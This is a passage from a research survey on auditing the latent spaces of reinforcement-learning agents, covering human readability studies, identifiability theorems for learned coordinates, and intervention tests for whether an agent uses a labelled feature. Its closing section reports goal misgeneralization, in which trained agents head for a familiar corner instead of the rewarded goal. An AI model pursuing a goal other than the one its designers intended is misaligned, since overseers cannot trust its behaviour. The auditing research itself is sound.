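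For each dataset, 15 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk tried three models in random order and answered five questions per model. The disentangled model had one slider for each true variable. The entangled model was an ordinary autoencoder. The third, a variational autoencoder (VAE), was partly disentangled because it adds a penalty that tends to separate the variables somewhat.

| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Completion rate | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
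|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | True variables | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| Sinelines | True variables | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.9 |

The difference between the disentangled and entangled models is large and remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the 435 tests that Ross and colleagues ran. DCI, MIG and the completion rate also rank the three models in the same order on both datasets. This is encouraging for anyone who uses DCI and MIG as a stand-in for readability, but the agreement covers only six models, two of which have perfect scores because Ross and colleagues built them from the true variables. The differences between the VAE and the other two models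 were only marginally significant.

The middle rows are the most informative for a partition. Both VAEs have MIG scores close to those of the autoencoders, although people completed far more of the tasks with the VAEs. Both VAEs also score 0.40 on DCI, but people found the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the true variables and the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder. Ross and colleagues suggest that this difference depends on which variables were mixed. The Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for slope and height. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, which confused one of the participants who thought aloud.

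That is the same kind of mixing as c + r and c − r. A controllable part with rotated axes can pass every test of the partition and still be tedious to interpret one number at a time. A two-dimensional plot would help, because the viewer can see the rotation at once.

### A quiz that picked the wrong model

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler test, in which participants saw a picture and had to say whether one latent number was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either examples from each range or rows of pictures in which only that number changed. Each version had another 15 participants per dataset, which brought the total for the artificial datasets to 90.

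No difference between the models on this quiz passed the corrected significance threshold. On Sinelines, with examples from each range, people answered 81% of the questions correctly for the entangled autoencoder and 65% for the true variables. On dSprites, they answered 61% correctly for the autoencoder and 75% for the true variables.

This result came from the questions. A rotation close to zero looks almost the same as a nearly full turn, so "low" and "high" were hard to tell apart even for someone who knew that the number meant rotation. The autoencoder's examples, however, sometimes looked so alike within each range that people could answer by matching pictures, and the participants who thought aloud described doing this without trying to work out what the number meant. This is a concern for any quiz about latent plots, since a high score may only show that two pictures look similar.

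Something similar might explain the slider results. Participants who didn't understand the sliders could still nudge each one and watch whether the agreement went up, and many did so with the autoencoder. This strategy succeeds more often when a model can draw only a small range of pictures. Ross and colleagues reply that people did best on Sinelines with the model that used the true variables, even though it had the largest range, since it could reproduce every curve exactly. Participants also tended to improve over successive questions with the disentangled models, as expected if they were learning what the sliders did.

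### Handwritten digits

The third dataset, MNIST, contains pictures of handwritten digits. It has no list of true variables, so DCI and MIG cannot be computed and human performance is the only score. Ross and colleagues tested seven models with 15 people each, 105 in total. They lowered the required agreement to 75% and allowed 45 seconds before a skip.

With five latent numbers, people completed 38% of the tasks using the autoencoder, 40% using the VAE and 51% using InfoGAN, which learns separate codes for the digit and its style without labels. They completed 62% using a model trained to make its latent numbers statistically independent. They did best, at 73%, using a version of that model also trained on digit labels, so that one control selected the digit. With ten latent numbers, the rates were 35% for the autoencoder and 71% for the label-trained model.

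The 35% is probably too high because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed all seven questions. That left only 42% of participants for the ten-number autoencoder, compared with 88% for the label-trained model, so the true gap between the two is likely to be larger than the published one.

Ten students also did the digit task while thinking aloud, five with each size of latent space. Only about 20% could label any of the autoencoder's controls, while everyone could label at least one control in each of the other two models they tried. For the label-trained model, several people independently chose similar labels, such as rotation and thickness, as readers should when a feature is readable. But the students' ratings of how well they understood that model fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5 when it had ten latent numbers instead of five. The online participants completed almost as many tasks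 with ten as with five, so being able to use the controls is evidently different from feeling that one understands them.

### Agents usually have no decoder

The slider task needs a decoder, which Ross and colleagues name as a limitation. This requirement excludes many agents, including Kooi and colleagues' maze agent, which has only an encoder. The task also gets harder with more sliders, and Ross and colleagues doubt that anyone could take in a hundred latent numbers at once.

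A designer could train a decoder afterwards on the frozen encoder, but either the decoder or the latent vector could then cause a blurred or wrong picture. Sliders can also produce combinations that no real scene has, such as an agent inside a wall, and the decoder was not trained on those.

Another option is to show real observations. For a grid world with a door and a key, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues picked a value of one latent variable and displayed a random observation with that value. Repeating this for a range of values shows roughly what the variable encodes. However, the observations may differ in many other ways, so a viewer has to work out what they have in common.

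The task could also run in reverse, with the reader seeing only the latent plot and placing the agent, the key and the walls on an empty maze. The simulator could measure the error in maze squares. This needs no decoder and tests the skill that matters to an auditor. It would also avoid the problem with matching pictures, as long as the reader had no examples to copy from.

The method is the main part of the 2021 study that applies to agents. It is to compare a readable model with an unreadable one, give people a task with a right answer, and check that the task can distinguish the two models. The completion rates are weak evidence about agents, because the sliders controlled all the information in a picture, whereas an agent's latent space may leave out most of the scene and change with every action.

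### What studies of agents have measured

There seems to be no published experiment in which people read an agent's partitioned latent space. A search of preprints from June 2025 onward found none. Even work on displaying ordinary latent spaces is scarce. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists only three examples, all grouping the internal states of Q-networks that play Atari games. However, researchers have tested other explanations of agents on people.

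The closest work is *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* by Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021). It explains the actions of an agent that plays Space Invaders by showing how the screen would have to change for the agent to choose a different action. In one example, removing one enemy made the agent move right instead of moving left and shooting.

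Their explanation model, but not the agent itself, contains a kind of partition. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and training against an adversary removes information about the agent's action probabilities from them. A generator then rebuilds the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so it has to get the missing information from the probabilities. Participants saw only the generated images.

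In the first experiment, 30 people rated how realistic the pictures looked. In the second, which is more relevant, participants had to say which of two agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship, but it scored almost as well as the normal one, and people could not spot the problem by watching it play. Olson and colleagues report that non-experts identified the flawed agent more effectively with their pictures than with no explanation. The pictures also worked better than a simpler method, which searched 25 million recorded states for the most similar one in which the agent acted differently.

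This is a demanding test, because participants had to learn something about the agent that its behaviour did not reveal. However, Olson and colleagues used a stronger adversary setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its pictures easy to see, so some of the visible difference between the two agents' explanations may come from the setting rather than the flaw.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people could predict failures. Their method explains a driving agent with prototypes, which are typical scenes for each action. One group of 25 people saw these scenes, and another group of 25 had no explanation. Both rated how safely the car would drive in 20 situations. In the ten familiar situations, where the car drove safely, the two groups gave similar ratings. In the ten with new road types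 and obstacles, where the car failed, the group with prototypes rated it more accurately.

Vamshi and Yang describe this difference without giving average ratings or a significance test. The design also allows a simpler explanation. Every unfamiliar scene ended in failure and every familiar one in safety, so people could do well by distrusting anything that looked different from the prototypes. That habit may be useful, but it doesn't require understanding how the agent chooses its actions.

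Two other studies did show people latent numbers. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree that imitates an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's rules use 16 unnamed numbers from the agent's encoder. Participants got the values for a game state, followed the branches and wrote down the resulting action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) repeated the task with 50 people. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

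A person can answer every question in this task correctly by checking whether one number is larger than another, without knowing whether feature 12 stands for a ghost, a wall or nothing. Both papers acknowledge that the features lack meaning. The results therefore measure how well people follow a written rule. It is also unclear which tree the 50 participants used. Their questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which appear in the earlier paper's worked example, while the example in *ReShap* uses features 7, 11 and 13.

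A reader may understand such a tree perfectly and still not understand the agent. In a lunar landing game, Qian and colleagues found that one tree chose the same action as the original agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return.

Of these designs, the search for a flawed agent would suit partitioned latent spaces best. For example, the agent that ignores the key feature and always walks to the top right could share a frozen encoder with a second agent that uses the feature. In mazes with the key in the top right, the two agents might follow the same routes, and their latent plots would then be identical. Readers could locate the key on every plot and still have to guess which agent was which. To tell the agents apart, they would need to see how each agent's actions change when someone moves the key.

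## Whether learned coordinates match the world's variables

Suppose the controllable part of the maze agent's latent vector holds the agent's position and nothing else, with the column x in one number and the row y in the other. Now turn this latent space by 45 degrees, so that the encoder outputs

z₁ = 0.71 · (x − y) and z₂ = 0.71 · (x + y),

where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. A step to the right used to change the latent position by (1, 0). After the turn, the same step changes it by (0.71, 0.71), so both axes shift. Neither number is the column any more, although the part still holds exactly the same information.

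An auditor who raised z₁ by 0.71 and left z₂ unchanged would put the agent half a column to the right and half a row down, at a point between four squares.

### What the training losses leave free

This turn changes none of the four losses that Kooi and colleagues use. The contrastive loss stays the same because two squares that lie three columns and four rows apart are still 5 units apart. The forward network can turn its input back, predict as before and turn the result. A prediction error of (0.3, 0.4) then becomes (−0.07, 0.49), which has the same squared length, 0.25. The adversary can also turn its input back, and the loss for the uncontrollable part doesn't involve the two turned coordinates.

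A rotation that moves position into the uncontrollable part raises the loss, because the network that predicts that part doesn't receive the action. If each step moves the agent by 0.3, a 45-degree rotation puts 0.21 of that movement into the uncontrollable part and adds about 0.045 to the loss for every unblocked step. Only the adversary, which is imperfect, discourages information about the walls from leaking into the controllable part. At best, then, the losses separate the two parts, but they don't determine the axes within each part.

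The exception is the bound on the encoder's output, which keeps both controllable numbers between −1 and 1. A floor plan that fills this range has corners 1.41 from the centre, so it must shrink by a factor of 0.71 to fit after a 45-degree turn. With six open squares in each direction, the distance between neighbours would fall from 0.40 to 0.28, and their contrastive loss would rise from about 0.006 to 0.025. Aligning the axes with the maze therefore gives a slightly lower loss if the plan fills the range. A plan that fits inside a circle of radius 1 can be rotated to any angle without shrinking.

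The loss never penalizes quarter turns or reflections of the latent space. This may be why Kooi and colleagues describe axes that swap or change sign between training runs, but no slanted axes. They note that these changes are consistent with a theory of contrastive losses. The theory guarantees that the world's variables can be recovered only up to an orthogonal transformation (any combination of rotations and reflections), so it would also allow a 45-degree turn.

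### Why pictures alone can't fix the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that unsupervised learning of disentangled representations is impossible without inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. The biases must concern both the model and the data. The result applies to a learner trained on separate pictures, with no labels, actions or order in time. It holds even if the true variables are independent of each other, and it allows the encoder to be any function.

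*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) describes a way to mix variables without changing their joint distribution. The construction converts each variable to a standard Gaussian (bell curve), rotates the variables together, and converts them back. The Gaussian cloud has equal spread in all directions, so rotating it doesn't change the distribution.

For example, a column at the 84th percentile and a row at the 50th correspond to 1 and 0 on the bell curve. Rotating that point by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, which both convert back to the 76th percentile. If the columns and rows are independent and evenly spread, the scrambled numbers are too. A simulator that stored the scrambled numbers and unscrambled them before drawing would then produce the same pictures with the same frequencies.

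In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues found that training methods achieved the properties their losses encouraged, but that identifying the well-disentangled models required supervision. A longer version of the work, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores don't always identify the same models as disentangled.

Biases in the model can be ordinary design choices. Kooi and colleagues count the size they chose for each part as one. Their convolutional encoder is probably another. Rotating the 36 numbers of the wall grid would leave the losses unchanged, but a network that keeps nearby parts of a picture together can't easily produce most such rotations. Zhang, Chen and Chen study a preference for simple functions. They prove that this preference can lead a network to the true variables if it trains on enough suitable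 tasks at once, whereas a single task never favours learning a shared representation. Their proof treats every variable as a string of bits.

Actions can also help match latent coordinates to the world's variables. The action "right" changes one latent number before the 45-degree turn and two after it, although the collection of pictures is the same. A training method can use this difference if it favors sparse effects, meaning that each action changes few latent numbers. An outside intervention that changes only one variable provides similar evidence. Recording actions isn't enough by itself, since Kooi and colleagues' forward loss takes the action as input and still has the same value before and after the turn.

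### Comparing each action with doing nothing

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues built their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), around sparse effects. It requires a no-op, an action a₀ that does nothing, so that the data show how the world changes by itself. Their example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp may flicker without anyone touching it, but comparing "press the power switch" with "do nothing" isolates the power variable.

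In the maze, suppose a step to the right succeeds 90% of the time, while an agent that does nothing drifts one column to the right 5% of the time. A transition that ends one column to the right is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely under "right" as under the no-op. The row doesn't affect this ratio, because "right" leaves the row's own behaviour unchanged and the same factor appears above and below the line. The factor that describes how states turn into pictures also cancels:

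log [T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀)] = log [T(s′ⱼ | s, a) / T(s′ⱼ | s, a₀)].

Here T is the probability of the next observation or state, x is the picture, s is the true state, and s′ⱼ is the next value of the one variable that the action affects.

ACF estimates the ratio with classifiers. It has a separate network E, called an energy, for each latent number. The energies for one action add up to an estimate of the log-probability of the next latent state, apart from a constant. To judge whether action a produced a transition, the classifier uses

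Σᵢ [E(z′ᵢ, a, z) − E(z′ᵢ, a₀, z)],

with a correction for how often the agent chose each action. Training takes transitions from the other actions as counterexamples. Two more losses make the energies pick out the real next state from a batch and guess the action from two successive states.

The theorem states when each latent number must correspond to one true variable:

- The true states form a connected, continuous space, and pictures and latent vectors are both smooth, reversible functions of the state.
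- For every variable, some action affects it in a way that differs sufficiently from its natural behaviour.
- The energies fit the true probabilities.
- For each action, the difference between its energies and those of the no-op varies with at most one latent number.

Under these conditions, each latent number is a smooth one-to-one function of a single variable. The order of the variables remains unknown, and the scale may be stretched unevenly, so equal steps across the maze could produce unequal changes in the latent number.

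The proof starts from the fact that, in the true coordinates, the ratio for "right" depends only on the column. By the last condition, the ratio also depends on only one latent number. If that number varied with the row as well, so would the ratio, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every variable that has its own action. Because the space is connected and everything changes smoothly, two latent numbers can't swap the variables they represent between regions.

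In the turned floor plan, the ratio depends on both z₁ and z₂ through their sum, so the last condition rules it out. But that condition applies to the solution that training reaches, and no loss enforces it directly. If every move lands with the same bell-shaped scatter in all directions, the probabilities split into separate factors for z₁ and z₂ just as they did for x and y. The energies then fit equally well in either set of coordinates, and every ACF loss is the same. The theorem guarantees that a sparse solution is correct, but not that training will find one. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that their classifiers encourage sparse solutions by competing to capture what is distinctive about each action.

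### Taxi, four rooms, a door and a key

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested ACF on 32×32-pixel images, using 150,000 transitions. The three main environments are grids, so the theorem's assumption of a continuous space doesn't strictly hold in any of them.

In the taxi world, ACF outperformed the other methods, although moving with a passenger aboard changes two positions at once. FourRooms adds the agent's facing direction, which determines whether "forward" changes the column or the row. Every method except ACF had difficulty with this. One of them looks for sparse effects but assumes that each action always affects the same variables, and it had trouble converging.

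DoorKey was the hardest environment. The R² scores compare each latent number with its matched variable and with the variable it leaks most about:

| Version of ACF on DoorKey | Matched variable (ideal 1) | Largest other variable (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.565 | 0.250 |
| Without the classifiers | 0.508 | 0.235 |
| Without guessing the action | 0.529 | 0.192 |
| Without picking the next state | 0.199 | 0.103 |

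On average, a latent number accounts for little more than half the variance of the variable it should represent. Part of this shortfall is expected because the average includes variables the agent can't control. For example, the door stays in one place throughout an episode, so no action can reveal its coordinates, and ACF failed to identify the vertical one. The average therefore understates how well ACF did on the variables the agent controls.

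The table also gives little support to the idea behind the theorem. Removing the classifiers, which make the comparison with the no-op, lowered the main score by 0.057, less than the reduced version's standard deviation of 0.077 between seeds, and leakage didn't get worse. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that every loss matters, but these numbers clearly support only the loss for picking the next state. For reading the latent numbers of a trained ACF model, its measured scores are a better guide than the theorem, which describes a solution that the model evidently hasn't reached.

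### Guarantees up to a rotation

Several results from 2026 give conditions under which training recovers the whole state, except for an unknown rotation or reflection. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses LeJEPA, a method that trains on pairs of related observations, such as nearby video frames. LeJEPA pulls each pair's latent vectors together and, like CF-JEPA, uses SIGReg to keep the overall latent distribution Gaussian.

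Klindt and colleagues assume that the true variables are independent and Gaussian, and that each changes by the same random process, with a correlation ρ between the two observations in a pair. The latent vector has as many dimensions as there are variables. The best encoder then outputs Qz, where z is the true state and Q is an orthogonal matrix. Nonlinear features are less correlated across each pair. If ρ is 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. They also prove that the Gaussian is the only distribution with this guarantee in the class of worlds they consider. They checked the proofs in the language Lean, taking some standard lemmas as given.

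Their most useful test for an auditor uses pictures of a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian process with ρ = 0.99, a linear map between the angles and the latent vector had an R² of 0.95 in both directions. When they instead trained on recordings of an agent moving the arm towards goals, the angles explained at most half of the variance in the latent vector.

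With frames eight steps apart, the latent vector predicted the two joint angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78, but the angles predicted the latent vector with an R² of only 0.50. The usual probe, which only predicts the angles from the latent vector, could have missed this mismatch. The recordings violated several assumptions, since the angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different rates and the angles could wrap around. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the mismatch came from goal-directed movement. Klindt and colleagues advise collecting data from exploration that resembles a random walk with equal spread in all directions.

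LeJEPA's theorem leaves out what actions do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, added them by assuming that the next state is

z′ = Az + Ba + noise,

where A and B are fixed matrices and z, a and the noise are Gaussian. The picture must determine the state. They prove that the best encoder and predictor recover both the state and the average effect of every action, up to one shared rotation or reflection, if two quantities are positive.

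One condition for the guarantee is that every true direction of the state is easier to predict than any nonlinear feature. Suppose the current state and action predict 80% of the variance in one direction of the next state and 70% in another. A nonlinear feature can reach at most 0.8² = 64%, so the condition holds. With 90% and 70%, the limit for nonlinear features rises to 81%, which is above 70%, and the guarantee no longer applies. In the experiments, the errors changed smoothly across this boundary, so missing the condition slightly need not cause a sharp rise in error.

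The other quantity is how much the actions vary once the state is known. Suppose that an action a moves an agent from position z to z + a, apart from noise, and that the agent always chooses a = −0.5z. The next position in the recordings is then always 0.5z plus noise. A model in which positions shrink by half at each step and actions have no effect would predict these recordings as well as the correct model, but it would treat the agent's position as uncontrollable.

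In principle, a small amount of exploration removes the ambiguity, but a learned model can still be wrong. If random variation accounts for a share σ² of the action's variance, Zhang and colleagues construct a predictor whose squared error on freely varied actions is 1/σ² times its error on the agent's own actions, or 100 times when σ = 0.1. An error this large is possible but not inevitable. In simulations with four ways of turning states into observations, models trained without random variation were accurate on the agent's own actions but inaccurate on others. More variation improved planning and the predictions for those other actions.

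Neither theorem covers the random maze, where walls make the effect of a move nonlinear. Both also allow rotations of the whole latent vector, which could mix the agent's position with that of a rolling ball. When Zhang and colleagues' assumptions hold, an auditor could undo that mixture. The learned effect of the actions is QB, so its columns give the directions in which actions immediately move the latent state. For example, if an action changes the true coordinates (agent, ball) by (1, 0) and the learned effect is (0.71, 0.71), the agent's position lies along that diagonal and the ball's along the perpendicular one. This recovers the partition, but if the agent moves in two dimensions, the auditor also needs the names of the actions to tell its row from its column.

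### Using each variable's trace in the picture

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a representation that is correct up to a rotation. It then uses each variable's footprint, the set of measurements that the variable ever affects, to choose the rotation. For example, if one variable affects measurements 1 and 2 and another affects 2 and 3, there are four links between variables and measurements. If two latent numbers each mix both variables, each number affects all three measurements, which makes six links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links.

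The guarantee requires that no two variables have the same footprint, though one footprint may contain another. It also requires that no fixed combination of the effects on a measurement cancels out. If both conditions hold, each latent number equals one true variable, apart from sign and order. In practice, DSReg estimates the links by local regressions around sample points and minimises the sum of the links' absolute sizes, which is easier to optimise than the number of links. It needs no labels and can be applied after training.

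In simulations where each variable had a distinct footprint, Zheng and colleagues recovered the individual variables almost perfectly, including with encoders trained from scratch. On two sets of rendered pictures, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted using the true labels. When two variables had identical footprints, it found the plane containing both but could not separate them, as the theory predicts. All the tests used simulated or rendered data, and the theorem relies on LeJEPA's assumptions about a Gaussian world.

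The maze agent is a difficult case. Moving it along a row or a column changes pixels wherever it passes, so over all positions both coordinates affect essentially the same pixels. DSReg could therefore fail to separate the two coordinates when given the raw image. Summing the brightness of each pixel column first would help, because on a plain background these sums change with the agent's column but not its row. Zheng and colleagues allow preprocessing fixed in advance, but here it would supply the axes that the auditor hoped to discover.

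### Which variables the available actions can separate

Actions determine which variables a method can separate, and those may differ from the ones a person would name. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that are experiments on an object with fixed properties. The model has one encoder for the observation and another that takes the action and adds noise to the latent numbers that aren't needed for that action. Training favours as much noise as possible, so each experiment tends to use a minimal set of numbers.

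Their theorem guarantees that, if outcomes are deterministic and the representation has no redundant numbers, information shared by several experiments is stored separately from the rest. If one experiment measures an object's mass, another its charge, and a third both, then mass and charge get separate numbers. Without the experiment on charge alone, the representation could equally well store mass and the sum of mass and charge, so only mass is guaranteed its own number.

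One simulated test used two experiments, a collision and motion through an electric field. The model learned the mass m and the ratio q/m instead of the charge q, because an object's path in an electric field depends only on that ratio. An auditor who expected charge and labelled the ratio as charge would be wrong, although the model had found a simpler description. Adding a magnetic field that the experimenter didn't control made both outcomes depend on both properties, and the two latent numbers became mixed.

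The same issue arises in ACF. If the maze agent could move only diagonally, its actions would change x + y and x − y independently, so a perfect ACF model would correctly use those as its axes, rotated 45 degrees from x and y.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) studies causal representation learning (CRL) and aims to recover a group of variables instead of each variable separately. The data come from several environments, each of which changes the behaviour of some unknown subset of variables. The theorem guarantees that the whole group of affected variables can be recovered without mixing in variables from outside it, but allows any smooth, reversible mixing within the group. This resembles the guarantee for IFactor's groups, but relies on changes between environments instead of rewards and actions.

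The changes must together cover every direction within the group, and no variable outside the group may influence one inside it. The theorem also assumes independent samples, a known number of variables and perfect reconstruction of the picture. In the random maze, walls determine where the agent can stand, so a group containing only the agent's position would violate the condition on outside influences. The group would have to include the walls too, which would defeat the purpose of the partition.

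Acartürk and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of a simulated robot arm. When stronger assumptions held, they recovered the six joint angles without labels during training, using 1,000 separate samples to calibrate the scales. For four joints, the errors were close to those of a supervised method that used about 6,500 labelled poses, but they were clearly larger for the other two. They then used a latent vector of 32 numbers and continuous video in which untargeted joints also moved. The part of the vector reserved for the joints predicted their angles with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 without the loss that encourages separation. That part therefore held information about the joint angles, but it may also have held other information, which this R² doesn't measure.

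### Labels for parts and labels for axes

For the two-part maze method, it is reasonable to say that one part holds the agent's position if probes of the whole part recover the position, and neither those probes nor paired changes reveal information about the walls. None of the theorems can replace these measurements, because the maze breaks at least one assumption of each. Saying that a single number in the part is the agent's column requires further evidence, even if the part holds only the position.

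For controllable variables, the auditor can easily check whether the latent axes match the world's by recording the average change in latent position after each unblocked action. If "right" gives (0.21, 0.21) and "up" gives (−0.21, 0.21), the latent map of the maze is rotated by 45 degrees. The auditor can rotate the latent coordinates back and adjust the first layer of the Q-network to compensate, so the agent behaves exactly as before. The auditor should measure the changes in different regions and mazes, since a warped map can have axes that are straight in one corner and slanted in another.

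An auditor can't identify the axes for the key or the walls from the agent's actions. In a simulator, the auditor can move the key one column at a time, then one row at a time, and check which latent numbers change. Without such data, the auditor may be justified in saying that the key's location is encoded somewhere in this part of the latent space, but a more specific label such as "the key's column" is a guess.

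Recordings of a trained agent are usually the easiest data to get, but they are poorly suited to this work. If an agent goes right on 98% of its visits to a junction, 1,000 visits provide only about 20 examples of the other three actions combined. The auditor should add random actions throughout the maze and include situations the agent rarely encounters, such as opening a locked door. The auditor should also record no-ops wherever something moves by itself, like the rolling ball, to separate its natural motion from the effects of the action.

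## Testing whether the agent uses a feature as labelled

If the key feature holds only the key's location, and its axes match the maze's columns and rows, an auditor can tell where the key is by reading the feature. The auditor still has to intervene on the feature to find out whether it guides the agent's actions.

### Three links from the maze to the action

For the key feature to guide the agent, the key's position has to affect the feature, and the feature has to affect the action. If the agent plans with a world model, the latent vector also has to affect the predicted next latent state in the right way. Each link needs its own intervention and pass criterion.

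| Link | Intervention | The link passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Environment to latent | Move the key in the simulator and encode the new picture | The key feature takes its usual value for the new location, and the rest of the latent vector stays the same |
| Latent to prediction | Change a latent value and run the world model | The prediction matches what happens in a maze with that change |
| Latent to action | Change the key feature and leave the picture alone | The agent steps along a shortest route to the new location |

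The paired-change test already covers the link from environment to latent, so this test covers the link from latent to prediction. Suppose neighbouring squares lie 0.3 apart in the controllable part, and the agent is at (−0.20, 0.40) with a wall on its right. The world model should predict that "right" leaves the agent where it is. The auditor then replaces the uncontrollable part with its value for the same maze without that wall. In the simulator, "right" would now move the agent to (0.10, 0.40). A prediction within 0.15 of that point passes, because it is closer to the correct square than to any other. If the model still predicts a blocked move, it may be relying on wall information that has leaked into the controllable part.

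To meet the criterion for the link from latent to action, an edit to a latent must shift the agent's actions in the direction its label predicts, because almost any edit can change what an agent does. In *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, researchers replaced a robot model's internal representation of the near future with one belonging to a different goal. The commanded joint angles changed by 0.030 radians on average, so the representation did affect the actions. But the commands shifted in favour of the other goal by only 0.56 millimetres, and the 95% interval, from −0.02 to 1.30, includes zero. The test therefore did not establish that the representation encodes the goal.

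Not every agent needs all three links. Kooi and colleagues tested a maze agent without planning, in which the world model plays no part in choosing actions. Even perfect predictions from that model would not explain why the agent turned left.

Moving the key in the picture and watching the agent's route tests the whole chain at once. Combined with the separate tests, this test helps locate a fault.

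| Does the feature follow a moved key? | Does the route follow an edited feature? | Does the route follow a moved key? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent uses the feature as labelled |
| Yes | No | No | The policy doesn't use the key's location |
| Yes | No | Yes | The policy gets the key's location from another part of the latent vector |
| No | Yes | No | The policy uses the feature, but the encoder fails to update it |

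When the encoder fails to update the feature, the agent still navigates well, but to a place where there is no key. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that navigate a grid. An agent with a wrong internal map can act sensibly according to that map and still miss the goal, so the paper decodes the map and judges the agent's actions against it.

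### The key or the corner

Kooi and colleagues put the key in the top right part of the maze and don't report moving it. An agent that goes to the key and an agent that goes to the top right would therefore take the same routes and earn the same return. We can't tell them apart by reading the agent's position and the wall map from the latent space, because both agents need that information to get around the walls.

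The network that turns this information into actions is still opaque, even with readable input. It has layers of 128, 512, 512, 128 and 4 units, which comes to about 400,000 weights if it takes all 38 latent numbers as input.

Kooi and colleagues plotted the planning agent's route on the latent floor plan, up to nine steps ahead, but the plot doesn't show why the planner chose that route. The planner relies on a separate network that predicts rewards from the latent vector. This network could have learned to predict reward whenever the two position numbers have certain values, in which case the planner would lead the agent to the corner whether or not the key was there.

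A swap test can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose two agents share an encoder trained on mazes with the key in many places. Agent A learned its policy with the key in varying places, and agent B learned with the key always in the top right. The auditor picks 200 new mazes in which the routes to the top left and top right separate early, and records which corner each agent reaches first within 50 steps. Touching the key doesn't end the episode. When the auditor overwrites the key feature, they have to do so at every step, because the encoder computes a new latent vector from each picture.

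The counts below are invented. Each cell gives the number of mazes in which the agent reached the top left first, then the number in which it reached the top right first.

| Key in the picture | Key feature | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | Unchanged | 3 / 194 | 4 / 193 |
| Top left | Unchanged | 188 / 5 | 11 / 184 |
| No key | Unchanged | 14 / 120 | 10 / 182 |
| Top right | Overwritten with "top left" | 176 / 15 | 9 / 186 |
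| Top left | Overwritten with "top right" | 13 / 178 | 12 / 183 |
| Top right | Overwritten with "top right" from another maze | 4 / 192 | 5 / 191 |

The agents look the same when the key is in its usual place, but moving it to the top left shows a difference between them. Agent B still reaches the top left in 11 mazes, but it also does so in 10 mazes with no key, so those arrivals are accidental.

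The edits show that agent A relies on this feature. In most mazes, it follows the overwritten value even when the picture shows the key in the opposite corner. Copying in "top right" from another maze changes almost nothing, so overwriting alone doesn't redirect the agent.

Moving the real key sends agent A to the top left in 188 mazes, while editing the key feature does so in 176. If the feature held all the information about the key and nothing else, the edited latent vector would be identical to the encoding of a maze with the key in the top left, and the two counts would match. A gap of 12 mazes is about as large as chance would plausibly produce. If the gap persisted in a larger sample, the auditor should look for information about the key elsewhere in the latent vector.

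The condition without a key is easy to leave out, and *CoinRun* (2023) shows why it matters. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end still collected it in 59.13% of levels when the coin was elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the agent was aiming for the coin, because a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent was better at staying alive on its way to the right. By our calculation, a gap that small would reach ordinary statistical significance only with about 1,400 levels per agent.

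### What happened when researchers moved the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the environment half of the swap test on a very similar maze. A mouse had to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to that corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

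In their best-known experiment, they trained CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

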